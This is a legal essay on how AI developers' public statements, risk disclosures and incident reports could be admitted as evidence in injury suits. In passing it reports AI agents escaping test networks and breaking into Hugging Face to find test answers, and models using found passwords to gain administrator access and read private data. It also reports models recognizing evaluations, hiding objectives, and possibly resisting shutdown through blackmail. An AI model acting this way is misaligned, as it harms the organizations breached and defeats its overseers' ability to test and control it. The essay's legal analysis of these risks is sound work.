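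Anthropic also publishes longer risk reports about its systems as a whole. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic aims to have independent outsiders review these reports, though it redacts some details before publication. thezvi reports that in one such review METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, questioned the report's method but agreed that the risk was low. In a lawsuit, Anthropic would stress the agreement, while a plaintiff's expert would start from the criticism, since a correct conclusion from a doubtful method might not hold for the next model.

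### Reports written after an incident

Unlike a framework or a system card, OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in was written after the harm. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, OpenAI said on July 21, 2026 that its agents (AI systems that act on their own) had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models. A swarm of them exploited previously unknown software flaws to escape their networks while looking for the answers to a test. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and METR released its own investigation that month, so a plaintiff would not have to depend on OpenAI's version.

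Because the report dates from August, it would be good evidence of what the agents did in July if Hugging Face itself sued, but poor evidence that OpenAI should have foreseen it. To show that, Hugging Face would need earlier material, such as a cyber threshold in the framework or a test in which a model had already tried to escape. The report would be much more useful to someone injured by runaway agents in October, because by then OpenAI had described the danger in detail and its competitors had presumably read the description.

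How a developer explains an incident matters as much as whether it reports one. Anthropic's models also broke into outside organizations during tests. According to Calvin's list, the company wrote in a letter to Congress that those incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later walked the letter back.

Each explanation exposes the developer to a different claim. If staff set up the test wrongly, the negligence claim is stronger, but the strict liability claim under § 20 is weaker because reasonable care would have prevented the break-in. If the setup was sound and the model got out anyway, the negligence claim is weaker and the strict liability claim is stronger. A plaintiff can plead both claims and leave the developer to choose an explanation, and she will want every draft of that explanation.

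### Anthropic's warnings to investors

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and it made the S-1 public on October 26, 2026. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* reports five confidential amendments before the public version, and notes that the SEC's staff may ask a company in this process to substantiate its claims or say more about its risks. Federal law also requires the chief executive and a majority of the directors to sign the registration statement. Amodei's lawyers will have a harder time distancing him or the company from the S-1 than distancing the company from his remark on a stage.

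The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. A plaintiff who cites the SEC's review would therefore be wrong to tell a judge that regulators had endorsed the warnings.

Under SEC procedures, a company must publicly file all confidential drafts of its IPO registration statement at least 15 days before it begins presenting the offering to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Comparing Anthropic's June draft with later versions would show whether its lawyers strengthened or softened a warning.

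The most quoted phrase in the filing is that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but the conditions attached to it matter more for strict liability. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the danger exists if companies don't build and run such systems with enough safeguards and oversight, particularly if the systems are "misused, replicated, weaponized, or allowed to operate with a high degree of autonomy". Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes another version, in which the risk arises "if not developed and deployed responsibly". Read literally, both passages describe the danger of carelessness, which § 20 doesn't count. The condition therefore helps Anthropic against strict liability claims, though its lawyers may not have had tort law in mind.

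Elsewhere in the filing Anthropic doubts that care is enough. It does what it can to reduce the risks, it told investors, but "there can be no assurance that our efforts will be successful". That sentence alone is weak evidence, because some version of it appears in almost every prospectus. The specific passages are stronger:

- Anthropic wrote that if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures, "we may be unable to adequately assess or mitigate the resulting risks", in a passage that Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, reproduces.
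- It wrote in the draft that models may know when its staff are evaluating them, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", as Hindustan Times reports.
- It noted that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result", according to Nolan.
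- It warned that when models help to build their successors, they could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", a phrase that also appears in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

All four concern the tools that a careful developer would rely on, so they bear on whether care can make the activity safe. The plaintiff can also use them to challenge the Opus 5.5 system card. Anthropic rated the misalignment risk "low" on the basis of its evaluations, and a month later it told investors that models can sometimes recognize when they are being evaluated. The company would answer that it told investors this because it takes the problem into account in its ratings, which is a fair answer if its documents show how.

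The passages in Anthropic's IPO filing about models defending themselves drew the most attention but may be the weakest evidence. Anthropic wrote that models could "resist shutdown" and engage in something like blackmail to stay in operation. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that the warning concerns advanced future systems and that Anthropic does not claim Claude behaves this way now. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, relying on other outlets, says the filing describes self-preserving behavior that some models have already shown. A litigant has to read the filing's risk factors before relying on either account. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* notes that Anthropic did cite actual events, the recent cybersecurity incidents, as an example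 of what a model's autonomy can lead to.

It is also unclear from the filing who holds the concern about existential risk. Nolan reports that the concern exists "within our organization", but in the fuller wording given by IBTimes UK, it has been raised "both within our organization and by other researchers, regulators, policymakers, and industry participants". Anthropic confirms that it knew of the concern, which is useful evidence of foreseeability, but does not adopt the concern as its own view. thezvi, who read the S-1 closely, complained that existential risk comes up "only in the passive voice" and that the company plays the danger down.

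#### The duller warnings

A plaintiff may get more from parts of the S-1 that made no headlines. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic told investors its agents could expose it to claims for bodily injury, property damage, harm to expensive equipment and the release of hazardous substances. These are physical harms of the sort § 20 covers, and unlike extinction, they would leave people alive to sue. Anthropic added that customers might sue even if they had configured or supervised the agent themselves, and that the terms of use limiting its liability might not be "enforceable or adequate".

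The developer can reasonably reply that every maker of machinery expects some injury claims. Foreseeing that an agent might damage a factory doesn't make the agent abnormally dangerous, and the same is true of a forklift. To show a highly significant risk, the plaintiff would need to combine these ordinary warnings with the warnings about misalignment that Anthropic can't reliably detect.

The warning about insurance is ambiguous evidence of how bad the harm could be. Anthropic wrote that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In the version CBS News prints, the sentence adds that insurers might lack sufficient "capacity or expertise". A shortage of capacity suggests enormous losses, but a shortage of expertise suggests that the risk is new and nobody knows how to price it, which can be true of risks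 that turn out to be small. Nolan's quotation stops after "capacity", and a complaint that did the same would invite correction.

Insurers' behavior partly supports the warning. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. This shows insurers backing away from AI in ordinary business use, where the typical loss is far from catastrophic, and a court could not tell from it which of Anthropic's two reasons motivated them.

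Anthropic also told investors that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. Together, these statements give a plaintiff evidence that Anthropic had a motive to hurry, but they also show that it accepts some slowing for the sake of safety. How much slowing is hard to judge from the draft filing, in which Hindustan Times found no figure for safety spending. Anthropic said separately in October that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research during a sample week in July.

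#### How much weight a risk factor deserves

Companies write risk factors to protect themselves, since shareholders can sue over dangers the company left out. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists of risks are common. A judge may therefore discount the whole risk-factor section as defensive drafting. But the SEC's rules discourage companies from listing generic risks, which helps a plaintiff who cites a specific one, such as models that recognize their own safety tests.

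Anthropic also had a reason to understate the risks, because it was trying to sell shares and had nothing to gain from frightening buyers more than the law required. Given that incentive and its lawyers' opposing preference for disclosure, the S-1 is probably better evidence of what Anthropic considers possible than of what it considers likely. The filing uses "could" many times, and the passages quoted in news reports give no probabilities.

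### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026. Risk factors took up about 38 of the 277 pages in its filing (14%), compared with about 80 of 261 pages in Anthropic's draft (31%) and 93 of 335 pages in the version Anthropic made public (28%).

A plaintiff may well use the gap to argue that Anthropic knew more than its rival admitted. xAI could equally use it to argue that the existential warnings reflect one company's culture and not the state of the industry's knowledge. Page counts are weak evidence for either argument because SpaceX also had to warn about rockets and satellites. Anyone suing xAI would have to compare what the two companies wrote about the same dangers.

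OpenAI has no public S-1 to compare. It said on June 8 that it had submitted a confidential draft, according to AllMind, and Yeni Şafak reports that it plans to wait until 2027 to list. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the law firms on the two offerings would word the end of civilization as a risk factor. OpenAI's lawyers can now copy or avoid Anthropic's wording. A plaintiff can ask OpenAI's executives to explain if its filing says noticeably less about the same technology, or cite both developers' statements if the filings say the same.

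### What California and New York require

Developers began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but California now requires it. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

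A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets its thresholds, tests models against them, reduces the risks, uses outside evaluators, protects its unreleased model weights and handles the dangers of using its own models internally. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarizing its assessment of catastrophic risk. It must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the company must alert the authorities within 24 hours.

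Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The statute exempts these summaries and the incident reports from public records requests, so an injured person would have to sue and then demand copies from the developer. Doing so could be worthwhile, since agents have been escaping from tests during internal use.

Injured people cannot sue under SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek its penalties. Its main value to them may be its definition of catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or the model's use, will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped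 its developer's or user's control, or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or committed what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

The wording closely resembles that of § 20, which requires "a foreseeable and highly significant risk". A plaintiff could argue that the statute requires thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", and that catastrophic risks are foreseeable by definition. On this argument, a developer that announces a model has reached one of those thresholds is announcing that the model could pose a foreseeable risk of mass casualties.

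A developer could attack this argument in at least three ways. "Material" is a lower bar than "highly significant", so the definition supplies only half of the phrase the plaintiff needs. The legislature used the word "foreseeable" to define what companies must report, and a company that reports under the state's categories has not agreed that they describe its product. The definition also covers deliberate misuse, and it doesn't require that the danger remain even when everyone is careful. No court has yet ruled on any of these points.

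A developer could also argue that it wrote the document because the law required it. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 but kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as its own policy, while acknowledging that the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements". A company's voluntary statements are better evidence of what it believes, so a plaintiff should quote the Responsible Scaling Policy where the two overlap. The Frontier Compliance Framework has a different advantage, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

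New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers reworked it in early 2026 to follow California's law closely, so it also requires large developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents, and leaves enforcement to the state. The most important difference for litigation is that a developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, while California generally allows 15 days. A report written that quickly will contain guesses about the cause, and some will be wrong. The plaintiff will still want the first version, because the company will have had less time to settle on an explanation that suits it.

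## Attributing a statement to the company and getting past the hearsay rule

A complaint can quote almost anything, because the rules of evidence don't govern allegations. The rules matter once the plaintiff has to prove her case, and a developer's first objection to an interview or a post will often be that it is hearsay. A statement is hearsay if someone made it outside the current trial or hearing and a party offers it to prove that what the speaker asserted is true. Courts distrust hearsay because the speaker wasn't under oath and the other side couldn't cross-examine him. If a plaintiff plays the recording of Amodei's 25% estimate to prove that the danger is about that high, she is relying on hearsay unless an exception applies.

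The hearsay exception the plaintiff needs covers an opponent's own statements, whether or not they are reliable. The advisory committee that drafted the federal rules wrote in its notes that these statements are admitted because of the adversarial nature of trials. A party can hardly object that it had no chance to cross-examine itself, and it can call a witness to explain what it meant. The federal rules classify these statements as "not hearsay", while California's code treats them as admissible hearsay, but the difference rarely matters in practice.

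A company can only speak through people, so the plaintiff also has to prove that the speaker's words count as the company's.

### The five federal routes

Rule 801(d)(2) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* lists five ways, lettered (A) to (E), to attribute a statement to the company so that the hearsay rule doesn't exclude it. The judge decides whether the plaintiff has shown the necessary facts, generally on the balance of probabilities.

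Paragraph (A) covers a party's own statement. A system card, a safety framework or a company blog post qualifies, and the plaintiff has to prove only that the company issued it. If she also sues an executive personally, his own remarks are admissible against him under (A), whatever job he held when he made them. Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world would be admissible under (A) against Altman but not against OpenAI.

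Under Rule 801(d)(2)(B), someone else's statement is treated as a party's own if the party adopted it or showed that it believed the statement was true. The plaintiff has to prove that the party knew the content and did something to endorse it, such as signing it. Silence can count as endorsement only if the party would naturally have objected to the statement had it been false. Large companies ignore most of what people write about them online, so their silence there should rarely qualify.

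Paragraph (C) covers people whom the party authorized to speak on the subject, such as a press officer. After Coxon resigned, an Anthropic spokesperson said that AI would bring "both enormous benefits and unprecedented risks", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Because Anthropic chose the spokesperson to answer reporters, the statement counts as Anthropic's.

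Paragraph (D) matters most for the warnings about extinction because it covers statements by employees the company didn't authorize to speak. The plaintiff has to prove that the speaker was the company's agent or employee at the time and that the statement concerned a matter within the scope of the job. Older law generally required that the employee's job include making the statement. The committee abandoned that approach because companies seldom hire people to make damaging statements, and courts were losing useful evidence. An employee's own description of the job isn't enough to prove the employment or its scope. A post signed by "a researcher at Anthropic" needs other evidence of the author's job, such as a staff page or a formal admission by the company.

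Paragraph (E) covers statements by a co-conspirator. The plaintiff would have to prove that a conspiracy existed, that it included the speaker and the defendant, and that the speaker made the statement during the conspiracy and to advance it. Signing the same open letter is not a conspiracy, and it is hard to see how a public warning about the speaker's own product would advance a conspiracy.

Since December 1, 2024, the rule has also covered successors. If a party's claim, defense or potential liability derives directly from another person or company, statements that would be admissible against that person or company are admissible against the party. White and Williams' *Changes to the Federal Rules* describes such a party as one that "stands in the shoes" of the speaker or the speaker's employer. The U.S. Supreme Court (2024) adopted the change in April 2024, and it settled a disagreement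 among federal appeals courts, according to the American Association for Justice's *Rule Changes Effective Dec. 1, 2024*.

Plaintiffs are most likely to use the amendment against SpaceX, which now owns xAI. When Musk talked in July 2025 about the chance that AI would turn out badly, his job at SpaceX arguably didn't cover AI models, but his role at xAI did. If SpaceX has taken over xAI's liabilities, the remark should be as admissible against SpaceX as against xAI. If xAI survives as a separate subsidiary, SpaceX will argue that it inherited no liabilities, and the plaintiff would be safer suing xAI as well. The amendment can also hurt plaintiffs. If a man killed by a malfunctioning AI agent had written to a friend that he always ignored its safety alerts, the developer could use that message against his estate.

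#### Reports of what somebody said

A news article about an executive's remark contains two statements, the executive's and the reporter's, and the plaintiff needs an exception for each. The reporter doesn't work for the developer, so the article is usually inadmissible to prove what the executive said, but a recording of the remark avoids this problem.

The same problem affects Coxon's claim that senior people "express fear privately". What the executives told him may be admissible under (D), but his post repeating it is itself hearsay. He could solve this by testifying about what named executives told him at work, and Anthropic could then cross-examine him. His testimony might be much more useful to a plaintiff than his post.

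### Why a guess can be admissible

No one, including Amodei, can know that the chance of disaster is 25%. An ordinary witness may testify only about what she personally knows, and the rules limit the opinions she may give. The advisory committee wrote in its notes to Rule 801 that an opponent's statements had always been free of both restrictions, and it favored "generous treatment" of them.

The best-known example is *Mahlandt v. Wild Canid Survival & Research Center* (1978), in which an employee who was keeping the center's wolf at his home left a note telling the center's president that the wolf had bitten a child. The trial judge excluded the note because the employee hadn't seen the bite, but a federal appeals court held that it was admissible against both him and the center. A court that follows *Mahlandt* shouldn't exclude an executive's percentage estimate of extinction risk merely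 because he was guessing, though the jury may give a guess very little weight.

The ordinary limits on opinion testimony do not apply to the executive's earlier statement, but they do apply to his answer if the plaintiff calls him to the stand and asks for the probability of extinction.

### California's narrower rule

A federal court applies the Federal Rules of Evidence even when California tort law governs the claim, while a California state court applies the state's Evidence Code. Federal courts generally hear state-law claims only when the parties are citizens of different states, so someone from Ohio suing Anthropic can usually choose either court. A Californian usually can't, because Anthropic is also a citizen of California.

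Two of the three California provisions closely follow the federal ones. Section 1220 covers a party's own statements, and § 1221 covers statements that a party adopted knowing their content. The third, § 1222, resembles paragraph (C). Public.Law's *Evidence Code section 1222* gives the test as whether the party authorized the speaker "to make a statement or statements for him concerning the subject matter". California has no counterpart to (D), so the text of the code does not cover statements by an employee who speaks about his work without authority to speak for the company.

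Sections 1221 and 1222 differ partly in timing. *Exception—Party's authorized admission* explains that the facts proving adoption come after the statement, when the party hears and endorses it, whereas authority must exist beforehand. Under § 1222 the plaintiff only has to produce enough evidence to "sustain a finding" of authority. This standard is easier to meet than the federal balance of probabilities, but it applies to a fact that is harder to prove.

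California courts have softened § 1222 by treating senior people as authorized because of their position. The leading case is *O'Mary v. Mitsubishi Electronics America, Inc.* (Sills, 1997). According to the appeals court's opinion, in 1990 Herb Craft, a vice president, called most of his managers into a conference room after a president's meeting and allegedly passed on an order to get rid of managers over 40. George O'Mary, a manager who lost his job that November, sued for age discrimination. The court granted him a new trial at which the jury could hear about the order, without requiring proof that Mitsubishi had appointed Craft to announce its policy on older workers. The state Supreme Court let that ruling stand (Los Angeles Times, *Ex-Manager Granted New Trial on Bias Charges*, 1998).

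A later appellate decision, apparently *Bowser v. Ford Motor Co.* (2022), went further. The Contra Costa County Bar Association's *Evidence Case Update* (2023) lists *Bowser* as a case on authorized admissions. According to a summary by the law firm Severson & Werson, the court held that § 1222 applies to statements made to colleagues as well as to outsiders. Relying on the state Supreme Court's decision in *Dart Industries v. Commercial Union* (2002), it also held that employees need not have been appointed to speak on a subject that lies within the scope of their authority. A job title is enough to prove that authority for people at the top of a company, but the plaintiff needs other evidence for lower-ranking employees.

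That brings California's rule closer to the federal one, but the two still differ. An engineer may work on a subject every day and have no authority over it, so his remarks could satisfy Federal Rule 801(d)(2)(D) and still fail § 1222.

A California plaintiff can also use an employee's statement by calling the employee as a witness. If his testimony contradicts something he said earlier, California generally admits the earlier statement as proof of what it asserts. Federal courts have done so only if the witness made the earlier statement under oath in a formal proceeding. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) backed an amendment that would drop that limit and described the change as consistent with the practice of many states, including California. On the usual timetable, the amendment would take effect on December 1, 2026, so federal litigants should check whether it has.

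### Four statements under both sets of rules

A chief executive's signature on the 2023 extinction statement should be admissible against his company in either system. The Center for AI Safety wrote the sentence, but he adopted it by signing. The dangers of AI are plainly part of his job, which satisfies (D), and in California his title shows his authority. The Center's press release presented Altman, Hassabis and Amodei as "CEOs of top AI labs". Under (D) it makes no difference whether the signer meant to speak for the company, so a developer could not keep the statement out under that rule by arguing that the list gave job titles only to identify people. The likelier problem is naming the right company. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, so a plaintiff suing Google's parent, Alphabet, would have to show which company employed him and why his words count against Alphabet.

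Amodei's 25% figure should also be attributable to Anthropic and get past the hearsay rule. He gave it on stage while he was Anthropic's chief executive, in answer to a question about AI's dangers. The company's S-1 makes it hard to portray his public remarks as a private matter. Nolan reports that Anthropic disclosed his reputation as a risk, and Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, relaying Politico, reports that the company told investors its executives' statements had already drawn criticism from politicians, industry figures and regulators.

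However, only Amodei's own words qualify. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that he explained "really, really badly" as meaning outcomes such as destabilized societies, existential threats or severe misuse of AI. If that explanation isn't in the recording, the words are the newspaper's, and the plaintiff can't use them to define what the 25% measures.

The two systems may treat Hubinger's post differently. A federal judge would probably admit it under (D), because Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science and was writing about whether anyone can align a superintelligence. His statement that "we" have no plan for doing so concerns his own department's work. His extinction estimate of more than 10% is a little more open to challenge, since forecasting human extinction isn't clearly part of anyone's job, but it is close enough to his field that it should be admitted too.

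It is uncertain whether a California court would admit the post. Hubinger is senior, but his title alone would not settle the matter, so the plaintiff would need evidence of his authority over the subject. It would help her if he approved the company's alignment publications, presented its research to outsiders or set its research priorities. Anthropic would reply that it has spokespeople for public statements, and that one of them answered Coxon separately. If the judge excluded the post, the plaintiff could still call Hubinger as a witness.

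The S-1 is the easiest of the four to attribute, because it is Anthropic's own statement under (A) and § 1220, and the directors and officers who signed it have adopted it too. It is harder to work out what Anthropic asserts in it. Newsbeast's summary says the company reports that *researchers and policymakers* have warned of catastrophe. That proves they gave the warning, but not that they were right, unless Anthropic also agreed with them. Anthropic could also argue from the S-1's passive voice, which thezvi criticizes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that it was only reporting others' warnings. The Los Angeles Times quotes a more useful sentence, in which Anthropic itself states that sufficiently advanced systems "could pose" such risks if developers act irresponsibly.

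Passages about actual events avoid this problem. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic also states as fact that one of them used a password it had found to get administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened a person's private information.

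| Statement | Federal court | California state court | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's signature, 2023 | Likely to pass, (B) and (D) | Likely to pass, §§ 1221 and 1222 | Signer worked for a different company in the group |
| Amodei's 25% | Likely to pass, (D) | Likely to pass, § 1222 | Plaintiff relies on an article instead of the recording |
| Hubinger's post | Probably passes, (D) | Uncertain, § 1222 | No proof of authority beyond his job title |
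| S-1 on existential risk | Passes, (A) | Passes, § 1220 | Passage only reports other people's concerns |

### "Personal capacity", founders and people who have left

Marks's "personal capacity" label shouldn't keep his thread out of federal court, because Rule 801(d)(2)(D) depends on whether an employee's statement was about a matter within his job and made while he held it, not on whom he claimed to represent. Otherwise any employee could protect his employer by adding a disclaimer to his profile. Marks's remark that researchers have nothing that can "robustly align" AI is about the field in which he leads research. His account of what AI developers in general believe is less likely to qualify, because Anthropic doesn't employ him to know what people at OpenAI think.

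The label matters more in California, where the dispute is about authority. If an employee disclaims any authority to speak for the company, the company has some evidence that he lacked it. That evidence isn't conclusive, because under *Dart* a speaker may have authority over a subject without being appointed to speak about it.

Being a co-founder doesn't make someone's statements the company's. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly control a share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to the Los Angeles Times, but shareholders aren't agents of the company merely because they can outvote everyone else. A plaintiff should rely on the job the founder held when making the statement. She can also use the founders' letter in the S-1, where they wrote that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic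 investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Anthropic filed the letter as part of its own S-1, so she needn't prove anything about the individual founders.

Altman's 2015 blog post predates OpenAI, so it isn't OpenAI's statement unless the company later adopted it, for example by linking to it approvingly.

A director's statements may also be hard to attribute to the company, because corporate law generally gives directors power to act together as a board, and one director isn't automatically the company's agent. OpenAI could therefore object to Christiano's comments on losing control of superintelligence even if he wrote them after joining the board. The plaintiff would point to his seat on the safety committee as evidence that his role included the subject.

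Statements employees make after leaving a company don't qualify under (D). Coxon's post might be a borderline case, because an employee serving out a notice period is still an employee. A plaintiff would want Coxon's termination letter to see when his job ended. The post doesn't qualify against OpenAI in any case, because he had left that company earlier.

### Replies and reposts

Coxon's post may still be admissible against Anthropic because Hubinger replied that "Jacob is correct here". An employee can adopt another person's statement just as a company can, and if Hubinger's reply counts against Anthropic under (D), so does whatever he endorsed in it. The word "here" limits how much of the post he endorsed. He clearly adopted the warning that AI could kill everyone, because he repeated it. But Coxon also wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", and a judge should be reluctant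 to read Hubinger's reply as agreeing with that, since he thought that Anthropic was trying its best.

Musk's comment that "Dario is right" raises a similar question. A plaintiff suing xAI could argue that Musk adopted every claim about the danger in Amodei's September essay. Musk could answer that he agreed with the proposal to slow down but not with every sentence. Altman's endorsement is easier to interpret because he repeated the words he agreed with, "we need to pace the frontier".

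A bare repost is weak evidence that the reposter adopted the statement. People also repost things to mock them, to inform others or to start an argument, and many write in their profiles that a repost is not an endorsement. To prove adoption, a plaintiff would need further evidence, such as an approving comment or a habit of using reposts to announce company positions. A repost by a developer's official account is better evidence than one by a researcher, because a company has less reason to circulate alarming claims about its own product that it thinks are false.

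### Several defendants in one suit

A statement attributed to Anthropic is hearsay if the plaintiff offers it to prove the danger against Meta. Meta didn't make the statement, can't explain what its rival meant and never had a chance to cross-examine the speaker. A plaintiffs' *Trial Brief* quotes *Greenspan v. LADT* (2010), in which a California appeals court described a party's statements as admissible "as to him". In a joint trial, the judge would, on request, instruct the jurors to consider Amodei's percentage only against Anthropic, but a lawyer for Meta would have good reason to doubt that they could follow that instruction.

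In a suit like the nonprofits' November 2026 case, which names five developers with very unequal records, the plaintiffs can't use one collection of quotations as proof against all five. For each developer, they need a statement it made or adopted, as when executives of several companies signed the same sentence in 2023. An expert witness may be able to rely on other developers' statements in forming an opinion about the industry, but that doesn't automatically allow her to read them to the jury.

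Courts don't automatically attribute a company's statements to its employees, either. In the wolf case, the center's board minutes also discussed the bite, and the appeals court held that they weren't admissible against the employee. A plaintiff who sues Altman personally can't use OpenAI's system cards as his admissions unless she shows that he adopted them.

### The developer's own reassurances

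The rule covers only statements that a party offers against its opponent. A developer that offers its own earlier words to prove they were true is offering hearsay. Anthropic's spokesperson told City AM that the company has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and a plaintiff could use that claim against Anthropic if it proved false. Anthropic couldn't show a jury the article to prove that its safeguards were strong. The same goes for a system card in which Anthropic rates a risk as "low".

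The asymmetry is limited because the developer has the witnesses. It can call the people who ran the tests, and an expert may rely on the test results. It may argue that a test log falls under the hearsay exception for routine business records, though a judge might doubt that the exception covers a report written for the public. It can also offer a statement to show what its executives believed at the time, which matters in a negligence claim or a dispute over punitive damages.

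The developer can also use Rule 106 to respond to selective quotation. If a party introduces part of a statement, the other side can insist that the jury hear any other part, or any other statement, that in fairness belongs with it. In a 2021 report reprinted by the Colorado Judicial Branch (2025), the federal rules committee said this right applies when the quotation is misleading. Federal courts had disagreed over whether the missing part could come in if it was hearsay. An amendment now allows it, and Carolina Academic Press' *2023-24 Supplement to Evidence* (2023) gives the effective date as December 1, 2023.

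The amendment should let in several passages that a plaintiff would prefer to omit. If she quotes Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, Anthropic can probably add his sentence that the risk from present models is low. If she quotes the S-1 on the four models that broke into other organizations' systems, Anthropic can ask for the accompanying statement, reported by Mills, that the company found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. Amodei gave his 75% chance that things go well in the same answer as his 25% figure.

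Rule 106 lets a developer introduce omitted material only if it corrects a misleading impression that the quotation created. The committee warned in its notes to the amendment that contradicting the quoted passage isn't enough. If a plaintiff fairly quotes a warning from the S-1, that doesn't entitle the developer to introduce all its system cards. California's equivalent, § 356 of the Evidence Code, may let the developer introduce more, because it refers to the whole of a conversation or writing "on the same subject".

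The judge may also limit how the jury uses the added passage. Some additions only show what the speaker meant, and jurors need not believe them for that purpose. Hubinger's sentence about present models shows that his 10% estimate was about future models, whether or not he was right about present ones. Anthropic would want jurors to treat the sentence as proof that present models are safe, so the plaintiff should ask the judge to instruct them not to.

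### Statements that show only notice

Sometimes the plaintiff can avoid all these requirements because she isn't trying to prove that the statement was true. If a neighbor tells a landlord that the stairs are rotten, the conversation proves that the landlord had a warning, even if the neighbor was mistaken. A statement offered for that purpose isn't hearsay, so it doesn't matter who made it. The plaintiff has to show instead that the defendant received the warning before the harm.

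Several statements that fail as admissions can still be admitted to show what a company knew. Meta's executives didn't sign the 2023 statement, but a plaintiff could offer it to show that Meta had heard the warning, if she can prove that they read it. Coxon's post can show that by the second week of September 2026 Anthropic knew one of its researchers considered the company reckless. That would help a plaintiff injured by a model in October, but not one injured in July. The S-1 passage quoted by IBTimes UK, which describes concerns about catastrophe among people inside and outside Anthropic, can be admitted for the same purpose.

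The jury can't treat a statement admitted only to show notice as evidence of the danger itself. If Anthropic asks, a judge who admits Coxon's post for that purpose will tell the jurors that they can't rely on it to find that AI could kill everyone. A plaintiff who has to prove a highly significant risk will need other evidence of it.

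## Other objections to admitting the statements

Even if the plaintiff has attributed a statement to the developer, or has offered it only to show notice, the developer can try to keep it from the jury. Its lawyers can argue that the statement is unrelated to the model that caused the harm, or that the word "extinction" would frighten jurors and keep them from judging fairly. They can also invoke rules that protect what companies do after an accident and what they tell the government. Tobacco, opioid and social media companies have tried most of these arguments, and judges have more often limited how jurors may use the evidence than excluded it.

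### Does a remark about future AI bear on a present injury?

Under Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. Section 210 of California's Evidence Code sets a similar test but also requires the fact to be in dispute. Guidance from the Tennessee courts (2022) on the state's version of Rule 401 describes the threshold as "a very low one".

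The developer's best argument is that the statements concern different AI systems from the one that harmed the plaintiff. Hubinger's extinction estimate, for example, is about superintelligence, not present models. On this view, the estimate would not help a plaintiff suing over damage that an existing agent did to a factory.

*Nolte v. AbbVie, Inc.*, a suit over testosterone treatment, gives this argument some support. The advocacy group Public Citizen had written to the Food and Drug Administration asking for more warnings about cardiovascular injuries, and in earlier cases the court had found the letter relevant to whether the treatment causes such injuries. Nolte claimed no such injury, and the court granted Nolte's request to exclude the letter. The ruling is weak authority because AbbVie didn't object, but it shows how a warning relevant to one plaintiff's injury can be irrelevant to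 another's.

The plaintiff's reply depends on defining the dangerous activity as developing ever more capable models, not selling one of them. Under that definition, a remark about where development leads describes a risk of the activity she is suing over. Judges do admit evidence that goes well beyond the harm in the case. In West Virginia's opioid litigation, the state's Mass Litigation Panel (2022) let it use national evidence that could have had an effect in West Virginia.

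A judge should have little trouble admitting statements about current methods, such as Marks's remark that nothing can "robustly align" AI systems. Statements purely about superintelligence need a link to the injury. An expert could provide one by testifying that the flaw that caused the injury, such as a model concealing what it was doing, is the same flaw the speaker expects to be catastrophic in a stronger model. Without that testimony, a judge may well exclude these statements.

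In a California court, the developer could also concede that it knew of the risk. Its knowledge would then no longer be in dispute, so statements that proved only knowledge would be irrelevant. Few defense lawyers would make this concession lightly, because jurors deciding a negligence claim would take the company's knowledge as given.

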